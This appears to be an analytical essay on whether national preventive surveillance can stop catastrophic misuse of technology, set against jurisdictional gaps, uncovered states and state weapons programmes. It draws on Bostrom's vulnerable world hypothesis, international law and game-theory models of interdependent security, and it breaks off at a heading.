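# Jurisdictional gaps and state actors as limits on national preventive surveillance

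## National preventive surveillance and the limits of jurisdiction

Preventive surveillance is monitoring meant to find and stop a destructive act before it happens. Governments already do some of it when police watch a suspected terrorist or banks report unusual transfers. Some philosophers and security writers think governments may have to go much further because of the risk of catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or lasting collapse across many countries. If a few people could do that with ordinary materials, a government might have to watch everybody on its territory closely enough to stop those few. However, a national system of this kind does not reach beyond the country's border or restrain the government that runs it, and adding more cameras would not remove either limit.

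### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for such monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a gray ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, secrecy would eventually have failed because physicists elsewhere would have discovered the same method, and no government could have rid the world of glass and metal.

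The hypothesis is that something like this lies ahead. If technological development continues, Bostrom writes, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", the one way out being that civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". To count as devastation, an event has to do at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of humanity, or as cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

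- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
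- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which comes to over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He infers this figure from the variety of human character (hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion, plain curiosity) rather than from a count, and points out that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The threat of punishment does little to deter such people. Reducing their number would not help much either. He guesses that halving it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one willing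 killer or thousands to bring down civilization, and halving their number prevents collapse only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. He therefore argues for surveillance and interception rather than deterrence or persuasion.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities largely by who does the damage. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The bomb made of glass and metal is one example. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Imagine that navies could easily track one another's missile submarines, so that neither of two nuclear powers could count on being able to retaliate. Whichever struck first would come through fairly well, and each would know that the other knew it. In a Type-2b vulnerability,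 a great many actors each do a little harm and the harm adds up, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and everyday emissions led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. (He also has a Type-0, for sheer accidents, which falls outside the subject of misuse.)

Policing the population mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities. Authorities can usually hold polluters accountable for their emissions after the fact, so most Type-2b cases don't require catching them in the act. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help with Type-2a and suspects it could do harm, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

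### The High-tech Panopticon

The strongest form of national preventive surveillance would look like what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something, the feed goes to an officer at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom expects falling prices to make this affordable before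 long.

On his account, whether preventive surveillance would catch a plot depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from activities nobody wants to forbid. Growing cultures for an attack, for example, can look like ordinary biology, which makes it harder to spot than assembling a bomb from glass and wire.

Bostrom calls his argument a "pro tanto reason", meaning a consideration in favour that others may outweigh, so the news stories that presented the essay as a call for total surveillance were not quite right. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he makes the strength of the reason roughly proportional to its probability. He grants that such a system could protect despots from rebellion but says almost nothing about how to weigh that, because he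 offers no overall verdict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, is similarly ambivalent. It mentions surveillance when discussing how those in power might lock in their values, and adds that surveillance could also help to stop bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup.

### Making law, judging and enforcing

Even if a government built a complete preventive surveillance system, its cameras would be of little use without police who could act on what they showed. Police powers mostly end at the national border.

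International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three parts (Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*): prescriptive (the authority to make rules), adjudicative (the authority to decide cases) and enforcement (the authority to make people comply, which includes the power to search, seize and arrest).

A state can apply its laws to conduct outside its territory. It may forbid its own nationals to do something anywhere in the world. It may also punish foreigners abroad who threaten its essential interests, for instance through terrorism, and states increasingly claim the right to punish those who injure their citizens. States may prosecute genocide, torture and a few other crimes regardless of who committed them or where. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) reports that such claims, once exceptional, are now common, largely because more people cross borders and more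 companies operate in many countries. A state's courts can try many of these cases, but only at home unless another state agrees to host them. A Scottish court could sit in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie airliner bombing because the British and Dutch governments had signed an agreement for that one trial.

A state's power to enforce its laws hardly extends beyond its own territory. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a Frenchman over the deaths of Turkish nationals, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, let the Turkish trial stand by the casting vote of its president. It also held that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory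 of another State". Kamminga finds the case peculiar in several ways but regards this part as uncontroversial. Each state has exclusive authority over its own territory, and foreign police who make arrests there usurp some of that authority unless the state consents. Governments give consent by treaty, and police forces often arrange investigations through informal contacts without a formal agreement.

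Governments kept the rule against policing on another state's territory even in a treaty on pursuing criminals across borders. In the preamble to the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), as published by the Council of the European Union, the parties say they are determined to deny safe havens to cybercriminals, but article 5 gives them no right to do police work in one another's territory. The treaty instead provides common definitions of offences and a system for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Progress on these measures has been slow. More than a year after the signing in Hanoi, Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, described implementation as unsettled. In January 2026, the member states could not agree on rules of procedure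 for their conference.

The limit is legal, and strong states sometimes break it. Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960. In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in his own country and took him to the United States for trial. The US government called this a judicial "extraction mission", but the head of Chatham House's international law programme was not persuaded (*The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro*, 2026). A legal blog post, *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026), explains that US criminal law may well cover what Maduro allegedly did, but that the United States cannot enforce that law in another state without its consent. A raid is also a poor substitute for monitoring, because the raiders must already know whom they want and where that person is, which is what preventive surveillance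 is meant to find out.

### Three kinds of gap

A jurisdictional gap is a place, person or activity that no participating government can lawfully and effectively monitor and stop. The definition includes "effectively" because a government can have all the legal powers it needs and still not use them. Gaps arise in three ways.

One jurisdictional gap is a state that does not run the required monitoring because it is unwilling, unable or unconvinced. It could be a poor country without the equipment, or a rich democracy whose constitution protects privacy. Bostrom holds that even one such state would be unacceptable if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. He compares it to a failed state that has become a refuge for pirates and terrorists.

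That comparison confuses refusing surveillance with being a haven, which is a territory where dangerous actors can work because its government tolerates, protects or fails to notice them. A country that refuses to put cameras in people's homes may still arrest a bomb-maker as soon as its police hear about him, while another may install all the cameras but exempt a militia that its president finds useful. The two categories can overlap when a government fails to notice dangerous actors, since it may have missed them for lack of monitoring. But a government that lacks equipment may accept help, and one that is protecting somebody probably will not.

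The remaining gap is work on weapons of mass destruction that a government orders, funds or knowingly permits. Surveillance can work perfectly and still fail to prevent this, because the officers who watch the feeds work for the same government as the scientists who build the weapon. Foreign courts are also a weak check. Kamminga notes that the International Court of Justice has held serving heads of state and foreign ministers immune from prosecution in other countries' courts, even for crimes against humanity. In Bostrom's scheme, this gap falls mostly under Type-2a, for which he prescribes effective global governance rather than better policing.

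### One plot, three countries

In a hypothetical case, five citizens of country A decide to release an engineered pathogen. They order laboratory equipment from a firm in country B. Two of them fly to country C, rent a workshop, take delivery of the equipment and start work, intending to release the pathogen in C's capital.

If State A runs a system like the High-tech Panopticon, its officers may overhear the planning and arrest all five, which is the best chance anyone will have to stop them. Suppose the software misses the planning because the five are careful, and two of them leave the country. A's ban on making such weapons still applies to them because they are its nationals, and its prosecutors can charge them in their absence if A's procedure allows it, but A cannot search their workshop abroad.

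B's officers see only a sale, because the same equipment goes to many lawful buyers and they know nothing of the conversation in A. They could hold the crates at the port if somebody warned them in time. After the ship sails, they can do little more than question the firm about its customer.

C's government sees only two foreigners with a lease and some boxes. Only C's police may lawfully enter the workshop on their own authority, but at the start they have the least reason to do so. If C monitors its residents and visitors as closely as A does, its police may notice the work itself. The odd purchase, the two travellers and the rented room are each close to worthless as evidence alone, but they begin to look like one plot if all three governments also share what they know.

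If C is a non-participating state, it has no surveillance of the workshop, so detection depends on A or B having caught something earlier. If A has, and telephones C, C's police may get a warrant and reach the workshop by evening. Without earlier detection, the work goes on unseen. If C is a haven, the call does not help, because the ministry files the warning without acting on it or an official passes it on to the tenants. A may then know everything about the plot and still have no lawful way to stop it without C's help.

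In the state programme version of this example, C's government employs the two scientists, the firm in B believes it is supplying a public health institute, and the target is another country. When A sends its warning, C's government learns how much A has found out. Sharing information, which was the remedy when all three governments were honest, therefore helps the people making the weapon.

The effect of a gap also depends on which stage of the plot falls in it. If A has no monitoring and C does, nobody hears the planning, but C's officers may still catch the two at the bench.

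The workshop could also be outside every country's territory. On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and warships of other states generally may not board it without that state's consent, except in cases such as piracy. A laboratory on a ship registered in a non-participating state would therefore be a mobile gap in surveillance. An embassy is legally part of the host country's territory, but under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations the host's police may not enter unless the head of the mission agrees. Foreign military bases raise a related difficulty because, as Kamminga explains, the agreements that govern them can give the home state exclusive jurisdiction over crimes by its own troops. Embassies and bases are open mostly to governments and the people they choose to admit, so they are more likely to shelter a state programme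 than five private plotters. Private plotters could more easily use a ship, since anyone with enough money can charter one.

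## Whether one uncovered country is enough to defeat surveillance

Governments have always tolerated jurisdictional gaps because a fugitive abroad can usually do only limited harm. That reasoning would not hold for a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. For such a threat, Bostrom thinks it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" lacked both the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens and any other mechanism that prevented misuse with virtually perfect reliability. His standard allows alternatives to surveillance, although he does not say in that passage what they might be.

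### The single-state argument

Bostrom makes the argument in one paragraph. It has four premises:

1. A few people with common skills and materials can make the weapon.
2. The harm from one release spreads to every country.
3. The plotters can do all the work in the country without surveillance.
4. Nothing stops the outbreak after the release.

If all four hold, everybody's safety depends on the country with the least control, however well the others police themselves.

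The premise about skills and materials is a stipulation, and it holds in full only when the ingredients are available nearly everywhere. In Bostrom's imagined case of "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year to produce an agent that kills billions from one point of release. He thinks civilization would probably last only a few years once that became possible, but he does not claim that anyone can do it now. He also expects that some dangerous techniques would at first need special equipment and trained biologists, perhaps for several years. During that period, a country with no advanced laboratories could go without surveillance and add very little to the danger. An uncovered country would also add little if plotters needed something that only monitored countries supply. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else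 needed a synthesis machine. A plotter in an uncovered country would then have to send an order abroad, where somebody could refuse it.

There is better evidence that the harm would cross borders. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theory paper from 2020, starts from the observation that an outbreak anywhere puts all other countries at risk, so a government that relaxes its controls may harm everyone else. The economist Scott Barrett describes an earlier case in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, so other countries could not prepare, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. Still, diseases take time to spread, and some places can keep them out for a while. New Zealand kept Covid-19 largely out for more than a year by closing its border, but its government had advance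 warning.

Whether plotters could finish the work in the uncovered country depends on what that country has in place of mass surveillance. Its police still have informants, warrants and customs records, and they will catch some plots. Bostrom would presumably reply that this is not good enough. He points out in a note that rape and murder continue even in highly functional states that try to prevent them, and with this weapon one success is too many. The premise also covers people who would have to move to the uncovered country first. In another note, on access to laboratories, Bostrom warns that bad actors could "shop around" for lax rules. How many would do so is an empirical question.

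These premises explain why Bostrom is so hard on countries that refuse for good reasons. He would call such a state "a delinquent member of the international community" even if its institutions otherwise worked admirably. His comparison with a pirates' refuge fairly describes the neighbours' exposure, because a virus released in a free country is as deadly as one released in a lawless country. But it is misleading about what the neighbours can do, since a working democracy can act on a warning and may accept narrower controls that its constitution allows, such as licences for laboratories. Bostrom also says only that other states "would have ground for complaint", which is much weaker than saying they would have a right to make the refuser comply.

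### How large a gap can be

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the gap. Apart from the world's population, all the inputs are assumptions, which nobody has measured:

- The world has 8.2 billion people, and one in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That makes 8,200 potential attackers, in proportion to population in every country.
- Each attacker whom nobody is watching has a 0.1 per cent chance of success per year, whatever the others do.
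- Surveillance, where it exists, stops every attacker.

The expected number of successful attacks per year, λ, is the number of unwatched attackers multiplied by 0.001. The chance of at least one success in the year is then 1 − e^(−λ), the usual formula for rare and independent events.

With no surveillance anywhere, λ is 8.2 and at least one success per year is practically certain. If governments cover 95 per cent of humanity, 410 million people and 410 attackers remain outside the system. λ then falls to 0.41, and the yearly chance of at least one success is 34 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten years without a successful attack is below 2 per cent.

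The risk is higher if attackers can move. If a tenth of the 7,790 attackers in covered countries go to uncovered ones, 1,189 are outside surveillance and the yearly chance rises to about 70 per cent.

To bring the yearly chance below 1 per cent, governments could leave only about 10 million people unwatched, roughly the population of Portugal, because a group that size would include about 10 attackers. A 1 per cent risk every year still adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. To hold the risk to 1 per cent for the whole century, governments could leave out no more than about 100,000 people.

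Whether one small uncovered country is nearly tolerable or disastrous depends mostly on how many attackers would move there, which can matter much more than the country's size. Suppose the only gap is one country of 10 million, and a tenth of the attackers elsewhere move there. It then has 829 attackers, all but 10 of them from abroad, and the chance of a successful attack each year is 56 per cent.

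The figures also depend on how hard the attack is. If each attacker's chance of success were ten times lower, governments could leave 100 million people unmonitored at the same level of risk. If an attack took five people, as in Bostrom's example, the 410 attackers outside a system covering 95 per cent of people could form at most 82 teams. If each team had the same 0.1 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk would be about 8 per cent, and probably less, since attackers would have trouble finding one another.

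The least realistic assumption is that surveillance stops every attacker it covers. If every country took part but the system missed 1 per cent of attackers, it would miss 82, as many as an unmonitored country of 82 million people (about the size of Germany) would contribute. One uncovered country is therefore decisive only if monitoring everywhere else is close to perfect or if attackers can easily reach that country. A government that misses 1 per cent of plotters at home has little reason to single out a small, unmonitored neighbour that attracts no plotters from abroad.

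### One city or the whole of civilization

Whether a gap is acceptable depends on the weapon. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is now about 1.23 billion people. He thinks that if a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the most that person could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The table shows how long the same assumed attackers would take, on average, to reach the threshold if nobody moved.

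| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed to reach 15% of humanity | Time with no surveillance | Time with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (one city) | 1,230 | 150 years | 3,000 years |
| 10 million | 123 | 15 years | 300 years |
| 100 million | about 12 | 1.5 years | 30 years |
| 1.23 billion or more | 1 | about 6 weeks | 2.4 years |

These times are rough estimates. They leave out population growth and count only deaths, although a long collapse of the world economy would also qualify as devastation and might come sooner. Governments would also change their policies after losing a few cities.

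If each attack destroys one city, 95 per cent coverage would cut losses from about eight cities a year to about two every five years. That would be a very large success, even with 410 million people outside the system. If one attack ends civilization, the same coverage would delay the end by a little over two years on average. That would not solve the problem, but the coverage may still be worth having, since people could use the time to work on a vaccine.

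Bostrom draws much the same distinction. If five people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might survive and the technology might not quite count as a civilizational vulnerability. A pathogen that was just as hard to make, but could kill billions from one release, would count. Attacks that each destroy one city can also become intolerable if the bombs are easy enough to make. If a tenth of all unwatched attackers succeeded every year, the world would lose 820 cities annually without surveillance and 41 with 95 per cent coverage. Few people would be satisfied with that result, even though the proportional improvement is the same.

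A pandemic can start anywhere, but attackers have to carry a bomb to its target. If border inspections make that difficult, they may use the bomb where they built it, and the uncovered country would suffer a large share of the damage. Its government would then have its own reasons to reconsider staying uncovered.

### Weakest links and total effort

Economists describe these cases in terms of public goods, which are benefits that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be excluded from. Beneficiaries are tempted to free-ride by letting others contribute. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good for everyone, while only the largest contribution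 counts for a best-shot good.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the defence of a city. If the builders work together on a single wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If each is responsible for one stretch and the enemy can climb over the lowest, the wall is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good.

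Barrett applies the distinction to states. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are a total-effort good, because it doesn't matter where they happen. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to eliminate the disease can undo the campaign. He also counts defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country would leave all the others vulnerable.

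Surveillance against city-destroying bombs is closer to total effort, at least if attackers stay where they are. Each additional million people under surveillance removes one potential attacker, whichever country they live in. Surveillance against a civilization-ending pathogen is much more like a weakest-link good, though not exactly one, because the number of attackers at large is still a sum across countries. The chance of survival does not rise in step with coverage, however. It barely changes while other large gaps remain open, then rises sharply when the last one closes. Starting from no surveillance, preventing 0.4 attacks a year raises the chance of surviving a year from about 0.03 to 0.04 per cent. When only 0.41 attacks a year remain, preventing 0.4 of them raises it from 66 to 99 per cent.

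When attackers can move between countries, both threats come closer to the weakest-link case, in which one uncovered country is enough to defeat surveillance. Attackers who can choose where to operate will look for the country with the weakest surveillance, whereas those who stay at home are spread across all countries.

The incentives depend on which kind of good surveillance is. In Varian's model, each party benefits if the system works and bears a cost for each unit of effort. In the weakest-link version, nobody gains by doing more than the party that does least, so everyone matches the lowest effort, up to the point where further safety is no longer worth its cost to them. Many outcomes are stable, including one in which nobody does anything. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the best stable outcome. The number of parties makes no difference if they are all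 alike, but if their costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. The world has almost two hundred states, and the cost of universal surveillance would be very high for some of them, such as a democracy with strong privacy law.

Hirshleifer is more hopeful because he finds that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than total-effort goods, since nobody can shirk and count on others to make up the difference. He thinks this helps explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. The last country without surveillance would be in a similar position, because it would know that its own decision determined whether every country was covered.

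However, if one gap made all other surveillance useless, and one government was certain never to join, people elsewhere would have no reason to pay for a High-tech Panopticon or live under it. Anyone who accepts the strict single-state argument should therefore be less willing to support a national system that has no prospect of becoming universal. Partial coverage is easier to defend for someone who thinks that attackers seldom move, that the weapon may destroy cities rather than civilization, or that a two-year delay is valuable.

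### Defence as a substitute for coverage

A pathogen that escapes all surveillance may still fail to kill billions. Health authorities eventually contained SARS by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and fewer than a thousand people died despite the initial secrecy. Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis often make similar arguments. Fast vaccines, good protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and perhaps improvements to the human immune system could make the risk from an uncovered country tolerable without monitoring what people do at home.

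The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives a reason to take this seriously. It discusses what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and easily executed instructions for causing immense destruction. Nielsen now thinks the danger depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics and the technology of the day, which were all he considered at first. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Similarly, fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws.

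Surroundings can also make a harmless-looking technology lethal. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to produce oxygen and an intense spark, one of them might set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide as the fire spread. They could hardly have prepared a defence against something they did not know was possible. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

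He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. He believed the friendly hypothesis for most of his life, but recent science has made him doubt it.

Defences can make up for large gaps in surveillance. If they contain nine releases out of ten, again purely an assumption, then with 95 per cent coverage and no attackers moving, the yearly chance of a catastrophe drops from 34 to 4 per cent. If a tenth of the covered attackers move, it drops from 70 to 11 per cent. If defences contain 99 releases in 100, governments could leave a billion people without surveillance and keep the yearly risk at about 1 per cent. To keep the risk that low with no surveillance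 at all, defences would have to contain 999 releases in 1,000.

Defences such as masks and vaccines also avoid the problem of an uncovered country. A government cannot lawfully install cameras abroad, but it can store masks and build vaccine factories at home without another country's permission. Some of the benefits then spread to other countries, and a government that would never agree to monitor its citizens may well accept a free vaccine for them. Barrett uses the polio vaccines as an example of a best-shot good. A private American charity paid for the research, and doctors now use the vaccines all over the world.

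The general policy is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development and recommends it, for instance through better disease outbreak monitoring and air filtration. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a similar programme called "d/acc". Nielsen is sympathetic, but he points out that both men leave open how to make this profitable. Protection is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. He considers taxing technologies that endanger others as one remedy. He is also uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because each new protective technology gives more power to the people who build it.

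Bostrom's reply to the objection that vaccines or masks would be enough is that a pathogen that defences would contain in time is by definition not a Type-1 vulnerability. The single-state argument applies only where defences fail or arrive too late.

Defences might fail against every release, not just a few. Even if a laboratory discovers a vaccine on the same day that someone else discovers the weapon, the vaccine has to reach billions of people, while the weapon has to work only once, in one place. Attackers can also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not stop. It is therefore risky to treat "nine releases out of ten" as if the outcome of each release were independent of the others. If there is an even chance that the defences will fail against every release, then with 95 per cent coverage the yearly risk is still at least 17 per cent, however well they would have worked otherwise.

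The reply is correct, but largely by definition. It leaves open whether any real pathogen will ever meet that definition, and this is where Bostrom and the defensive-technology writers disagree. Even if one did, that would not be enough to show that a single uncovered country defeats surveillance. Sufficiently easy city-destroying bombs are also a Type-1 vulnerability, and a small gap in coverage may be bearable against them. The single-state argument also requires that one successful attack be enough to devastate civilization.

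The timing of a defence may matter as much as whether one exists. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers the dangerous method and closing when protection becomes good and cheap enough. If protection takes five years, the attackers assumed to be outside a system covering 95 per cent of people have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once before it is ready. If only 10 million people are uncovered and nobody moves to join them, the chance is about 5 per cent. Near-complete coverage would then have to last only until the vaccine or filter was in place. However, Bostrom warns that adequate protection against some weapons may be impossible, in which case the coverage would be needed permanently.

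Governments may well prefer defence whether or not the argument holds. Barrett expects them to spend less on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention, and it cannot rely on the others to stop an attack. But a stockpile protects the country that holds it even if the uncovered country never adopts surveillance.

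## Why governments refuse or fail to take part

A government may stay outside a monitoring system because it is unwilling, unable or unconvinced, and a remedy that works on one government may be useless on another. For example, money will do little to persuade a government that is hiding a weapons programme to take part, and threats will not enable a government to police a desert it does not control.

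### Unwilling, unable and unconvinced

Unwilling governments understand the threat and could run the system, but prefer not to. Some object that it would infringe people's rights, and might accept a narrower scheme in which judges decide who can see the data. Others worry that sharing recordings, or letting foreigners check that the cameras work, could reveal military and commercial secrets, because the cameras also record soldiers, engineers and ministers. They would want to keep the data in the country and show inspectors no more than necessary. Governments that want a strategic advantage are probably the hardest to satisfy, because they may be sheltering a useful militia or keeping open the option of building a weapon. They would take part only if they were confident that their rivals had given up the same advantage, or if a reward or penalty outweighed it.

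A government may be unable to take part because it cannot afford sensors, reliable electricity or trained analysts. Foreign donors can pay for much of that. A government that has lost control of part of its territory is harder to help, since equipment is no use where officials cannot go. It may need a ceasefire first, or may have to let foreign teams work in the country.

An unconvinced government doubts that anyone can make the weapon, expects the attack to happen somewhere else, or has more urgent problems. It needs evidence, which is hard to provide because no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and a convincing demonstration that a weapon is easy to make would also show attackers how.

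Outsiders can't always tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to take part. An unwilling government may say it can't afford to, because that sounds better than refusing and may bring in money. Donors can test the claim by offering the staff and equipment and seeing whether the government lets them in.

### Two states, one decision

Even a government that is willing, able and convinced may decide that surveillance is not worth the cost if its neighbour has none. The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security* for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. The same model applies to states.

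Two identical states, A and B, each decide whether to run a surveillance system at cost c. A state without a system has a probability p of suffering an attack prepared on its own territory, with a loss of L. The system removes that risk. But if the neighbour has no system, an attack prepared there causes the same loss with probability q, whether or not the first state has one. A second attack causes no further loss. Each state wants to minimise its expected total of costs and losses, and decides without talking to the other.

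If both run surveillance, each pays c and loses nothing more. If only A does, A pays c and still expects to lose qL to an attack from B, while B expects to lose pL. If neither does, each expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The second term includes (1 − p) because an attack from abroad adds to a state's loss only if the state has not already suffered one from home.

Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1000 and c = 95. These are the expected totals, so lower is better:

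| | B runs surveillance | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs surveillance** | A 95, B 95 | A 295, B 100 |
| **A does not** | A 100, B 295 | A 280, B 280 |

If B runs surveillance, A can pay 95 to remove an expected loss of 100, so it should join. If B doesn't, A's surveillance only cuts its expected loss from 280 to 200, which saves 80 but costs 95, so A should stay out. B faces the same choice. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both states run surveillance, or neither does. These are Nash equilibria, in which neither state gains by changing only its own decision. Both would much rather pay 95 than expect to lose 280, but a state that starts alone faces an expected total of 295, made up of 200 in losses and 95 for surveillance.

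The general condition follows from the table. When B stays out, A gains from surveillance only if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL.

Subtracting qL from both sides leaves c < pL − pqL, or c < pL(1 − q). When B joins, the condition is just c < pL. Both outcomes are stable when c lies between pL(1 − q) and pL, which here means between 80 and 100. (The working paper prints this inequality backwards at one point, though correctly elsewhere.)

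Other costs produce different problems:

| Cost of surveillance | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Each runs it, whatever the other does |
| 80 to 100 | Both run it or neither does |
| 100 to 280 | Neither runs it, though both would be better off if both did |
| Above 280 | Neither runs it, and neither would gain if both did |

Between 80 and 100, the states need little more than assurance, because A has no reason to cheat if it believes that B will join. A small subsidy of just over 15 would also work, since it would make surveillance worthwhile for A even if B stayed out, and B would then join at its own expense. Between 100 and 280, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking its promise, so somebody has to enforce the agreement or keep paying for it.

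An unconvinced government is also a problem in this model. If it thinks p is 0.05 rather than 0.1, surveillance is worth at most 50 to it, so it will not pay 95 even if every other country has joined.

### Many states and tipping

As q approaches 1, pL(1 − q) approaches zero. While B stays out, A's surveillance is worth only 10 if q is 0.9, and 1 if q is 0.99. A pandemic can have this effect, but it depends on what q measures. Kunreuther and Heal define q as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag after accepting it, but in their payoffs it is the whole chance of harm from the other airline. A virus may be almost certain to cross the border once somebody releases it, but if the chance that somebody in B does so is 10 per cent, q in the payoffs is 0.1 and A's surveillance is still worth 90.

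For a pandemic, q gets close to 1 mainly because many countries are unprotected. If 20 of them each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being the source, the chance that at least one will be is 88 per cent, and A's own surveillance is worth about 12 units. With 50 such countries it is worth about half a unit, so a government that paid 95 for it would waste nearly all of the money.

More participants do not always make the problem worse. In the airline version, a bag can blow up only one plane, and an unprotected airline passes it to any particular one of the others with probability q/(n − 1), where n is the number of airlines. If nobody else screens bags, a protected airline's expected loss from the others is

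X = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n−1)}L,

and screening pays if c < p(L − X). For ten airlines and the same numbers as before, X is about 183 and screening is worth 81.7, slightly more than the 80 it was worth with two. (The paper gives X as 18.4, which is roughly the value of pX.)

Kunreuther and Heal then consider computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others, which is much closer to a pandemic. The condition becomes c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1), so with q = 0.2 surveillance is worth 13.4 to the first of ten states to adopt it and 1.4 to the first of twenty. They conclude that if protection costs anything at all, it "can never be a dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever others do. This is strictly true only as the number of participants approaches infinity, since each of ten states would still act alone if surveillance cost less than 13.4. For almost two hundred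 states, the correction hardly matters.

The same formula gives some reason for hope, because each state that joins makes surveillance more valuable to those still outside. Suppose there are ten states and the system costs 50. A state will join if three others are outside, because surveillance is then worth 51.2 to it. If four others are outside, surveillance is worth only 41 and the state will not join. So if six states commit, a seventh will follow, and then the rest, since the system is worth 64 to the eighth, 80 to the ninth and 100 to the tenth. This is called tipping. If only five commit, no others follow. At the original cost of 95, nine states would have to commit before the tenth found it worthwhile to join.

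*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to participants who differ from one another and works out when one decision sets off a cascade. *Interdependent Security*, a policy brief by Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), suggests that one strategically placed company, or a small group, may bring in the rest, so policymakers should concentrate on persuading the key players. For surveillance, those would presumably be the most populous countries and the ones that make the laboratory equipment.

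### Pan Am 103

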